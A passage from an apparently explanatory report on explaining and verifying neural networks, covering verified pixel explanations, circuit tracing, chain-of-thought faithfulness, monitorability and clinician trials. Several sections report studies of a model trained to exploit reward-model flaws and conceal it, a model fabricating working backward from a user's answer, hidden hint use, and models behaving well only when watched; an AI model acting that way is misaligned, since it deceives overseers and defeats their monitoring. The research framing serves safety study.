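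The researchers also built a faster algorithm, FaVeX. It tries to free many inputs at once and halves the group if that fails. After it finds a single input it can't free, it tests the remaining inputs one by one. It also reuses earlier case splits and looks for new counterexamples close to the best earlier attempt. The table gives average results for images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The changes allowed to each pixel were larger for the larger networks.

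| ReLU units | Method | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | One pixel at a time | 71 | 3 minutes |
| 20 | FaVeX | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | One pixel at a time | 83 | 4 minutes |
| 100 | FaVeX | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | FaVeX, "unknown" pixels fixed | 248 | 45 minutes |
| About 25,000 | FaVeX, "unknown" pixels left to vary | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | FaVeX, "unknown" pixels fixed | 452 | 4 hours |
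| About 230,000 | FaVeX, "unknown" pixels left to vary | 457 | 74 minutes |

The figures for the largest network come from three images, so they are only a rough guide. After four hours per image, the method that fixes unknown pixels had found no pixel that could change the decision. The alternative found about 207 pixels that could change it in combination with the unknown ones. The two larger networks had been trained to resist small changes, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

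An explanation that contains 457 of 784 pixels is also hard to read, even when it is proven. De Palma and Urban call the single-colour version too coarse to give meaningful insight and suggest looking at the pixels that have counterexamples. In one of their pictures, these pixels trace a recognisable change to the digit. Size also depends on the order in which the search tests the pixels. For a small network that reads traffic signs, an older ordering gave explanations of 737 pixels on average, and the researchers' own ordering gave 352. Both sets of explanations were sufficient, so a large explanation may result more from the search than from the network.

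If the engineer already has a claim to test, she can often skip the search for a sufficient reason. To prove that grass colour doesn't move the runway outline in one image, she lets the grass pixels vary within the chosen range of colours, keeps the other pixels fixed, and checks whether the outline can move. If it can't, that is direct evidence for the claim about that image. A sufficient reason is more useful when she doesn't yet know what to ask.

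### Proofs about one dangerous mistake

A car that mistakes a stop sign for a "no passing" sign may cause less harm than one that mistakes it for a 60 km/h limit, but most verified explanations treat all wrong answers alike. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) describe ViTaX, a method that focuses on one wrong answer chosen by the user.

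ViTaX uses the gradient to rank the input values by how strongly each affects the score of the dangerous answer. It then looks for the longest run from the top of this list that can vary by ε without the dangerous answer's score reaching that of the correct one. Adding inputs can only make the guarantee harder to meet, so the method can use binary search. A list of 784 pixels takes about ten checks, compared with up to 784 for the deletion algorithm.

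The researchers compared ViTaX with VeriX, a 2023 method based on the deletion algorithm, using 100 images for each task.

| Task | Method | Input values in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | VeriX | 472 | 700 seconds |
| Digits | ViTaX | 121 | 12 seconds |
| Traffic signs | VeriX | 765 | 1,536 seconds |
| Traffic signs | ViTaX | 31 | 47 seconds |

The difference in time is real, but the set sizes measure opposite things. VeriX's set contains the values that must stay fixed, while ViTaX's contains the values that may change. A small VeriX set therefore means that the decision stays the same even if almost all of the image changes. A ViTaX set of 31 means that the proof lets only those 31 values vary and keeps the rest of the image fixed. Wang and colleagues present the smaller set as a more focused explanation, which may help a developer find the sensitive part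 of a sign. But a smaller ViTaX set gives a weaker safety guarantee, and they accept that a large set indicates a more robust model.

The set also doesn't show which values are enough to keep the correct answer. In one experiment, the researchers kept the highlighted values fixed and replaced the others with parts of images from the dangerous class. The traffic-sign network avoided the dangerous answer in 70 per cent of trials with ViTaX's values and 93 per cent with VeriX's. The remaining 7 per cent don't contradict VeriX's proofs, because replacing part of an image can change a pixel by far more than ε.

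The proof also compares only two answers. It establishes that the score for "stop" stays above the score for "60 km/h", but "no passing" could still score higher than both. This may be exactly what the safety case needs for a specific hazard, provided the developer states that the proof covers only this comparison and has other evidence about the remaining mistakes.

For more complex networks, with up to about 694,000 parameters, the researchers switched to the CP-Star verification method, citing work on probabilistic robustness. The name suggests conformal prediction, which uses a sample of a network's runs to set limits on its output. Kaulen and colleagues note that the conformal method in the same verification tool can provide only probabilistic guarantees. A certifier should therefore ask which method produced a "verified" explanation before accepting it as a proof.

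### What the proof covers

#### The stated range

Separate limits for each pixel allow noise patterns that no camera would produce. If one of these patterns changes the decision, the algorithm holds a pixel constant even though real conditions might never require it. The extra pixel makes the explanation larger, but the guarantee still holds.

Leaving out real inputs is more dangerous. Suppose a white runway marking has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt beside it 0.3. If the camera shifts by one pixel, some pixels change by 0.6, so a proof for an ε of 0.25 doesn't cover the shifted image, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Shadows and snow can change the image even more, and the proof doesn't cover those changes either.

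With simple sensors, too, a proof covers only the range of readings it was given. The reason "camera = 0.9" means that the car brakes for every radar reading from 0 to 1, including the 0 that a dead radar reports. If a dead radar reports an error code of −1 instead, the proof doesn't cover that reading until someone extends the range.

#### The property

Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so engineers usually use a verifier to check local robustness, which means that small changes to one image don't change the network's decision. This check takes the original decision as given, so someone still has to label the image correctly. If the network was wrong about that image, the proof shows that it is also wrong about slightly changed versions. At the airport with the broad taxiway, a verifier might prove that small changes never move the outline off the taxiway.

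The ACAS Xu requirements avoid this difficulty because distance, angle and speed have agreed meanings. But the ten requirements don't determine the right advice for many encounters, and each concerns a single output. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move. Ladner and colleagues describe tools that can analyse a network together with the system it controls, such as a car that must keep a safe distance for a set time. These proofs need a model of how the system moves, as did the proofs about VIPER's decision trees.

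#### The verifier

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so a proof counts as correct if no other tool finds a valid counterexample. The runner-up in 2026 was a verifier that two researchers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. Its score is encouraging, but a safety case would need independent evidence that its proofs are sound.

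Rounding can also mean that a proof doesn't hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic while it actually computes with rounded numbers. The competition's organisers found that a counterexample close to the limit may hold on one implementation and fail on another. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a slightly stronger property, for example that the braking output stays above 0.51 when 0.5 would be enough, if they can show that rounding errors are smaller than the margin.

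#### One neighbourhood or the whole domain

Most verified explanations of image networks cover the neighbourhood of a single image. At 74 minutes per explanation, the time for the largest digit network above, one machine would need about 14 years to explain all 100,000 images in the runway detector's test. A hundred machines could finish in less than two months, so computing time alone doesn't rule this out. But the proofs would cover only images very similar to those already tested. Images from an approach to the 201st airport would probably lie outside every one of these neighbourhoods.

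A proof about the whole operational design domain has to cover every input the domain allows. This is easy for the braking model, where the claim "The car brakes whenever at least one sensor reads 0.5 or more" covers all pairs of readings and takes two short cases to prove. A requirement for ACAS Xu can cover a large region of encounters because only five numbers vary. Dividing each number's range into ten parts gives 100,000 regions, which is feasible to check. Doing the same for only 100 pixels would give 10¹⁰⁰ regions.

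The taxiway task in the competition avoids this by changing the inputs. Researchers attached an image-generating network to the front of the steering network. The combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A verifier can then examine a whole range of positions and headings, with the images generated as part of the calculation.

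For the runway detector, a similar generator might take distance, sun angle and haze as inputs, the terms engineers use to describe its domain. The proof would then cover every image the generator can produce within the stated limits. If the generator never produces a wet runway under a low sun, the proof doesn't cover that combination. The developers would have to compare the generator's images with photographs from real approaches, and they could only do this for a sample.

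## How to judge explanations of large neural networks

The developers of a runway detector can name distance, haze and sun angle as quantities that a proof should cover, but nobody can describe everything a doctor might type into a hospital chatbot that drafts treatment advice as ranges of a few numbers. The chatbot is a *language model*, a network that continues a text one word or piece of a word at a time. Such models also have billions of parameters, far more than verifiers can usually handle. Developers therefore offer other explanations, drawn from researchers' studies of how the network works internally and from the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

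### Features, circuits and interventions

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Researchers do this work after training and with separate tools, so their accounts are post-hoc, but they aim to identify the mechanism itself, which Lipton counted as transparency. An assessor can judge each claim separately. A measured change in the output when someone switches off part of the network is a fact about the network, whereas a diagram of the mechanism is a description that may be wrong.

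A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that the network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Instead of studying single units, researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity that often match something people can name, such as the state of Texas. A *circuit* is a group of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. In an *intervention*, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature while the network is running and record what changes.

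Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at the AI company Anthropic look for circuits:

1. Train a second network to imitate part of each layer of the model, using a very large stock of features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Put these features in place of the original units. The result is a *replacement model*.
3. For one chosen prompt, add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original. Copy the original's *attention*, the part of the network that moves information from one word to another.
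4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and draw the result as an *attribution graph*.
5. Delete the weak contributions. This typically removes nine-tenths of the features and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained.
6. Intervene on the original model to see whether it reacts as the graph predicts.

Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small test model chose the same next word as the original in half of the cases, excluding easy ones where the original was very confident. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but only because the corrections force them to. Ameisen and colleagues note that the two models may still use different mechanisms, so the evidence for a graph has to come from the interventions.

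### What circuit tracing recovered

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It could have memorised that answer or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, and the graph showed both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin", and a weaker route led straight from Dallas to Austin.

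The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than a heat map over the word "Dallas" could give, because the graph predicted the result of an experiment that might have failed. However, it is evidence about only one question. The researchers also found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied, so an engineer who has found one circuit behind an answer cannot assume it is the only one.

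They also examined a model with a planted fault. Other researchers had trained it to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, for example by adding an unrequested verse to a poem, and to hide this when asked. One feature represented those flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. Suppressing it and a few related features cut the probability of an extra verse from about 48 per cent to 12 per cent. The features therefore revealed something that the model had learned to conceal. But the team had the advantage of knowing the fault in advance, as did the engineers in the earlier experiments who knew to look for a hospital's tag.

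Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The original graphs showed what information attention moved but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a way to explain that step. Anthropic also released software for tracing open-weight models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), so outside assessors can trace these models themselves. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have joined Anthropic's in replicating and extending the work.

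*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, says the idea that understanding how models work makes them safer is largely untested. It lists false confidence from partial or mistaken understanding among the field's risks. It also notes that a popular method for finding a model's features can produce different features when researchers rerun it from a different random start. A certifier who receives a list of a model's features should ask how many of them reappear in a second run.

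### Finding a fault and finding nothing

Engineers can use a graph as they would a heat map, to find a possible fault and then confirm it with a separate test. As with heat maps, a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and tracing would reveal such a mechanism one time in four. This detection rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often the method detects dangers; the quarter reported above is the share of prompts that gave insight. If tracing finds nothing, the risk falls only to 0.075/0.975, or about 7.7 per cent. It would fall to about 1 per cent if the method detected nine dangers in ten. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that, in a safety case, a failure to find problems would probably justify only "a very modest update", since they could easily have missed one.

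The choice of prompts also limits the search, because each graph describes only one response. When the method works, a trained researcher needs an hour or two to understand a graph in outline. Studying a thousand prompts would take one person most of a year, and a mechanism that acts only in rare conversations might not appear in any of them.

Optimists can reasonably reply that people can test only for the faults they think of. When the Anthropic team studied how the model writes rhyming couplets, they expected it to pick a rhyme at the end of the line. Instead, they found features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" already active before the line began, and changing those features changed the line. They did not have to guess this in advance to discover it. A model could also behave well in every test and differently in use, and a method that examines only behaviour is unlikely to detect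 this. Both points are reasons to search a network's internals, but they do not make an unsuccessful search any more informative.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A more demanding use of mechanistic interpretability is to produce a guarantee that holds even if the explanation is partly wrong. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots. Theirs was very small, with one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and its task was to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The researchers trained 151 copies, which were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

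They could measure that accuracy exactly because there are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Trying them all is a valid proof, but it is slow and becomes impossible for longer inputs. So the researchers worked out how the network finds the largest number. Its attention gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number, and it then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. For the input 12, 7, 40, 41, about 77 per cent of the weight goes to 41 and 23 per cent to 40, and the network answers 41.

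This knowledge lets a proof skip most of the inputs. Attention averages the effects of the numbers it reads. Roughly, if the network answers correctly when each smaller number appears without the other smaller ones, it also answers correctly when they appear together. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group, because those numbers receive so little weight.

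| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the mechanism; it tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths, and the averaging | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also the way attention grows with size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The operation counts are rounded to powers of two, and the guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. That loss still matters because a certifier would have to treat every input the second proof leaves unsettled as a possible error. There are about 790,000 of these inputs, while the network is wrong on about 13,000.

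The method is attractive for safety because the proof assumes the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. A poor explanation therefore produces a low guarantee but never a false one. The guarantee also measures how good the explanation is. Among proofs of the same type, the networks that fitted the simple description of attention more closely tended to get higher guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly presents compact proofs as a test for any account of a network's mechanism. The proofs also cover every possible input, unlike the verified explanations of single images.

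Explanations become harder to prove accurate as networks get larger. An explanation of a real network always leaves small remainders that look like noise. In practice they mostly cancel, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the most harmful way, unless someone can show that they don't. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's components separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. If each step of a calculation could inflate the result by 10 per cent, the result after 50 steps could be about 117 times the true value, even if it is actually almost exact.

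The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of what typically happens. That might make larger networks manageable, but a certifier would no longer have a proof. Their network also lacked components that ordinary language models have, and they learned nothing fundamentally new about it from the proofs. Compact proofs show how useful a good explanation could be, but for now no developer could use such a proof to certify a chatbot.

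### Whether written reasoning describes the model

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike reasons that a chatbot gives afterwards, this text can be part of the calculation, because the model uses it as input when generating the words that follow. But the network also does a good deal of computation between one word and the next, and that computation need not appear in the text. Written reasoning therefore has features of both transparency and post-hoc explanation, and a reader can't tell from the text alone which sentences contributed to the answer.

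Circuit tracing found one clear case in which a model's written working did not match how it reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute, by 5. The prompt included the user's own answer, 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and arrived at 4, but the graph of its internal steps indicated that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that the model did calculate the result. The researchers chose these problems because they had a good idea of what they would find, so the example shows that such a check can work, but not how often it would.

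Researchers can measure faithfulness on a larger scale without looking inside the network. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that suggests a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. A team at Anthropic did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and reviewed other work.

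| Model | Kind of hint | Share of influenced answers that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic's study) | Six kinds | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Anthropic's study) | Six kinds | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, lowest of Young's 12 | Six kinds | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, highest of Young's 12 | Six kinds | 89.9% |

Acknowledgement rates vary too much to quote a general figure. In a separate study of logic puzzles that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. In Young's experiments, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so doctors whose hospital showed them only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgements. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three ways of classifying the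 same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Training can also make what a model writes differ from what it does. The Anthropic team found that rewarding a model for correct answers improved its faithfulness slightly at first, but the improvement then stopped. When the reward instead taught the model to exploit hints, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

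*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is a reasonable point about the word "faithful", since a hint might lead a model to consider an option it would otherwise have ignored, and the arguments it then writes down might really determine its choice. The paper tested this on three fairly small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. But for a safety assessor, the omission can matter more than the rest of the text. Suppose a drug company's leaflet has been scanned into a patient's record and leads a chatbot to recommend that company's drug. The chatbot lists sound medical reasons and does not mention the leaflet. Even if each reason contributed to the choice, the doctor needs to know that the leaflet influenced it too.

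Engineers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing that reasoning. They can cut it short or insert a mistake, let the model continue, and see whether the answer changes. In an early study of Claude models that used this method, the influence of the written reasoning varied substantially from task to task. A stronger solution is to have the model write a program and let ordinary software run it. The answer then comes from the program, which people can review like any other code, although they still have to check that it represents the question correctly. As Young notes, this does not work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code.

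### Monitoring when the reasoning is incomplete

Some researchers distinguish the faithfulness of written reasoning from its *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can detect unsafe behaviour by reading it. They argue that reasoning can be useful even when it is not fully faithful, because text that leaves out half of what influenced an answer can still contain a warning sign.

Written reasoning is better suited to finding common faults across many uses than to checking one output. Suppose an irrelevant cue has influenced 20 of a chatbot's answers, and the written reasoning mentions the cue in a quarter of such cases. A doctor who checks one of those answers will probably see nothing wrong. If the mentions are independent, a monitor that reads the reasoning for all 20 has only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding no mention (0.75²⁰), so it would almost certainly discover the fault. But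 written reasoning can fail at both tasks when training has discouraged the relevant words. If the model mentions the cue only 2 per cent of the time, the monitor has a 67 per cent chance of finding no mention in all 20 answers.

Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that the new model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card, a longer report on the model's tests, called the change a "substantial decrease", according to Gizmodo. The evidence came largely from tests OpenAI designed to stress-test monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

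A model can become better behaved and harder to check at the same time, and a safety case has to account for both. Suppose an older model commits 20 violations in a month and its monitor misses 10 per cent of them, so 2 go unnoticed. If the new model commits only 10 but the monitor misses 20 per cent, 2 still go unnoticed. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. That is encouraging, but fewer flags can come from fewer violations or from poorer detection, so an assessor should ask what evidence the flagging system used.

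Future model designs may make the problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times and so can do more computation between written words. The experts it interviewed feared that competitors would copy and extend the design until nobody could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

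### What developers claim in safety cases

Aviation has used structured safety arguments for decades, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for the most capable AI models as still "nascent". The developers themselves make fairly modest claims for explanation. Anthropic's researchers warn against exaggerating how ready their tracing methods are for safety audits. OpenAI treats alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as its main protection against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. It also says the Astra results underscore the need for ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning. Mechanistic interpretability is an obvious candidate, and Barez and colleagues likewise regard it as one layer of defence among several.

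The value of an extra safety check depends on whether it catches faults that the others miss. Suppose tests before release miss 10 per cent of dangerous faults and a monitor misses 20 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, only 2 per cent of faults escape both. But if the monitor misses every fault that the tests miss, 10 per cent escape both and the monitor adds nothing. A model that had learned to behave well under observation might get past both checks for the same reason. A developer who multiplies the two rates has to show that the misses are independent, for example by planting faults that the tests are known to miss and counting how many the monitor catches.

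Such an experiment would also let a developer make a specific claim, for example that the monitor flags at least 90 per cent of cases where irrelevant text in the record changes the prescribed dose. The hospital could check this claim with a few hundred altered records.

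## How to test whether explanations help people catch errors

If a hospital relies on doctors to notice when a chatbot prescribes the wrong dose, it has to run experiments with doctors as well as test the software. An accurate explanation may not help a doctor who is busy, misreads it or trusts the system anyway, and a false one may persuade her to accept a wrong dose. Testing whether explanations are faithful to how the system works cannot detect either problem.

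### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementary performance

*Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. A person and a system achieve *complementary performance* if they do better together than either does alone.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to judging reliance by whether the system turned out to be right. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a system 99.999 per cent. If she is unsure and follows the system, she is acting sensibly, but in the one case in 100,000 where the system is wrong, it counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. They would rather ask whether she relied on whichever of the two was more likely to be right. That is fairer to her, but a safety case still depends on how many wrong outputs get past the people checking them. A trial should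 therefore report over-reliance as a rate, without treating each instance as a lapse of judgement.

### What a sound trial needs

The participants should be the people who will use the system, and some of the outputs they see should be wrong. One group should see the outputs with explanations and another the outputs alone, to separate the effect of the explanations from that of the outputs. Measuring complementary performance also requires measuring how accurate people are without the system. The main result should be the share of wrong outputs people catch, reported alongside the share of correct outputs they reject. Asking people how much they trust the system does not measure either share.

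*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made participants more accurate, but the study included no wrong advice for them to catch. Someone who agreed with every recommendation would have appeared to have excellent judgment. The researchers acknowledge this limitation.

Another group can receive false explanations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations of recommended insulin doses in ten cases without telling the doctors. If doctors decide equally well with shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

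Real errors are often too rare for a trial. The runway detector from the earlier example is wrong on one image in a thousand, so researchers would have to plant errors in a flight simulator. If they made a quarter of the outlines wrong, pilots would soon become more suspicious than usual, and the trial would probably overstate how many errors pilots catch. Researchers could instead show each pilot a single wrong outline late in the session, but they would need more pilots. Suppose 60 per cent of pilots catch the error without an explanation. About 40 pilots per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 30 per cent with an explanation, but the same chance of detecting a fall to 50 per cent would require nearly 400 per group.

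#### How average accuracy can hide missed errors

In this invented trial, doctors diagnose 1,000 X-rays with a system that is right on 900 of them. Without the system, the doctors would be right on 800.

| What the doctors see | Right when the system is right (900 cases) | Right when the system is wrong (100 cases) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| Output and explanation | 873 | 30 | 903 |

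With explanations, the doctors correct only 30 of the system's 100 errors instead of 60. Accuracy still rises from 87 to 90.3 per cent, because they also overrule the system less often when it is right, which is most of the time. The hospital could claim complementary performance, since 903 correct cases is more than the doctors or the system would get right alone.

If every mistake does equal harm, patients in this hospital are better off with the explanations. That could change in a hospital where the system is wrong on 300 of the 1,000 X-rays. If doctors there behaved the same way, they would be right on 810 cases without explanations and 769 with them. The explanations lower accuracy once the system's error rate exceeds about 19 per cent. A safety case that relied on doctors to catch 60 per cent of the system's errors would be wrong in both hospitals.

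### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a trial that meets most of these conditions, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

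In one study, 457 clinicians each assessed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six patients, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith's article from the researchers' university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0 per cent, which is the baseline for comparison in the table.

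| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. The trial therefore does not settle whether heat maps help against bias, but it makes it unlikely that they could fully restore the lost accuracy, because even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than without AI.

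The biased predictions did most of their harm by reducing specificity, according to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. Jabbour told the publication that the team had made the heat maps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. To benefit from the heat maps, a clinician had to see that the highlighted area was irrelevant, conclude that the prediction was unreliable, and then diagnose the patient without it. The published figures do not show which of these steps clinicians failed at.

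The trial was a web survey, so no patient was at risk, and the clinicians were fairly young, with a median age of 34. When treating a real patient, clinicians might examine a heat map more carefully, or they might have less time to look at it.

### People pricing apartments with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. In these experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. One version of the model added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Some participants saw this calculation and others saw only the resulting price. Another version used eight inputs, but the researchers chose apartments for which the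 two versions gave almost the same prices.

The main test was an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, far too much, because it added value for each bathroom without accounting for how few bedrooms there were. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's calculation corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference, estimated from the published test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second, which are small to moderate effects.

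People who saw the two-input calculation were better at predicting the model's prices. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where most people would have done better to accept its price unchanged.

The researchers suspected that the calculation distracted people from the odd layout, and that people who could work out the model's price in advance became anchored to it. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and the readable version no longer made them worse at correcting errors. In the fourth, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The readable model again led to worse corrections among participants who saw no warning. Those who saw the warning corrected the price more, and their corrections did not differ significantly between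 the readable and opaque models.

These participants were not property experts, and a wrong price hurt nobody, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital. But the study illustrates the difference between verifying a model and checking its outputs. The researchers read the model, saw that it added $350,000 per bathroom, and used this to design a test apartment that it would misprice. Showing participants the same calculation made them less likely to correct the price it produced.

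### What later studies found

In most of the more recent medical studies, a system's output helps clinicians and an explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent when working alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant.

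In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 trial, clinicians estimating gestational age also received help in stages, first a model's predictions and then explanations. The predictions reduced their average error. Adding explanations made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, which may mean that they used the explanations to judge individual cases. The researchers point out that repeating the task could also have made clinicians more confident.

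Neither result shows whether explanations help people catch errors, because average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer errors. Two other sources report more favourable evidence. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that some people who had misunderstood a radiology report switched to the right answer after seeing an explanation of a wrong AI prediction. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning.

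*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a trial in which clinicians saw both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved their overall performance, which combined accepting good advice with rejecting bad advice. But the review also lists this trial as one of three linked to over-reliance or related biases. Both findings can be true, as the invented trial showed, so a hospital would need to know how often clinicians rejected incorrect recommendations before counting on its own clinicians as a safeguard.

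The evidence also varies in quality. The review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, about 16 per cent of its total, as having a low risk of bias. One of these was a survey in which 97 clinicians gave heat maps high marks for trust and clarity. The biased diagnostic model shows why such ratings are not enough, since clinicians may like heat maps that do not protect them from a wrong prediction. The later studies support the earlier finding that explanations add little to average accuracy, but they do not settle how explanations affect error detection.

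### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok and Weld offer a reason for the disappointing results. They argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. This saves effort only if checking the answer with the explanation is easier than solving the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and 21 of those showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, so a stronger test would have someone classify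 them before a trial begins.

#### A case that meets the condition

Suppose a system classifies a maze as solvable and highlights a path. A person can trace the path to see whether it crosses a wall. Suppose checking a path takes her 5 seconds, solving the maze takes 60, and the system's path is valid 80 per cent of the time. If she checks every path and solves the maze herself only when the path is invalid, she needs 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 seconds on average. She also catches every invalid path.

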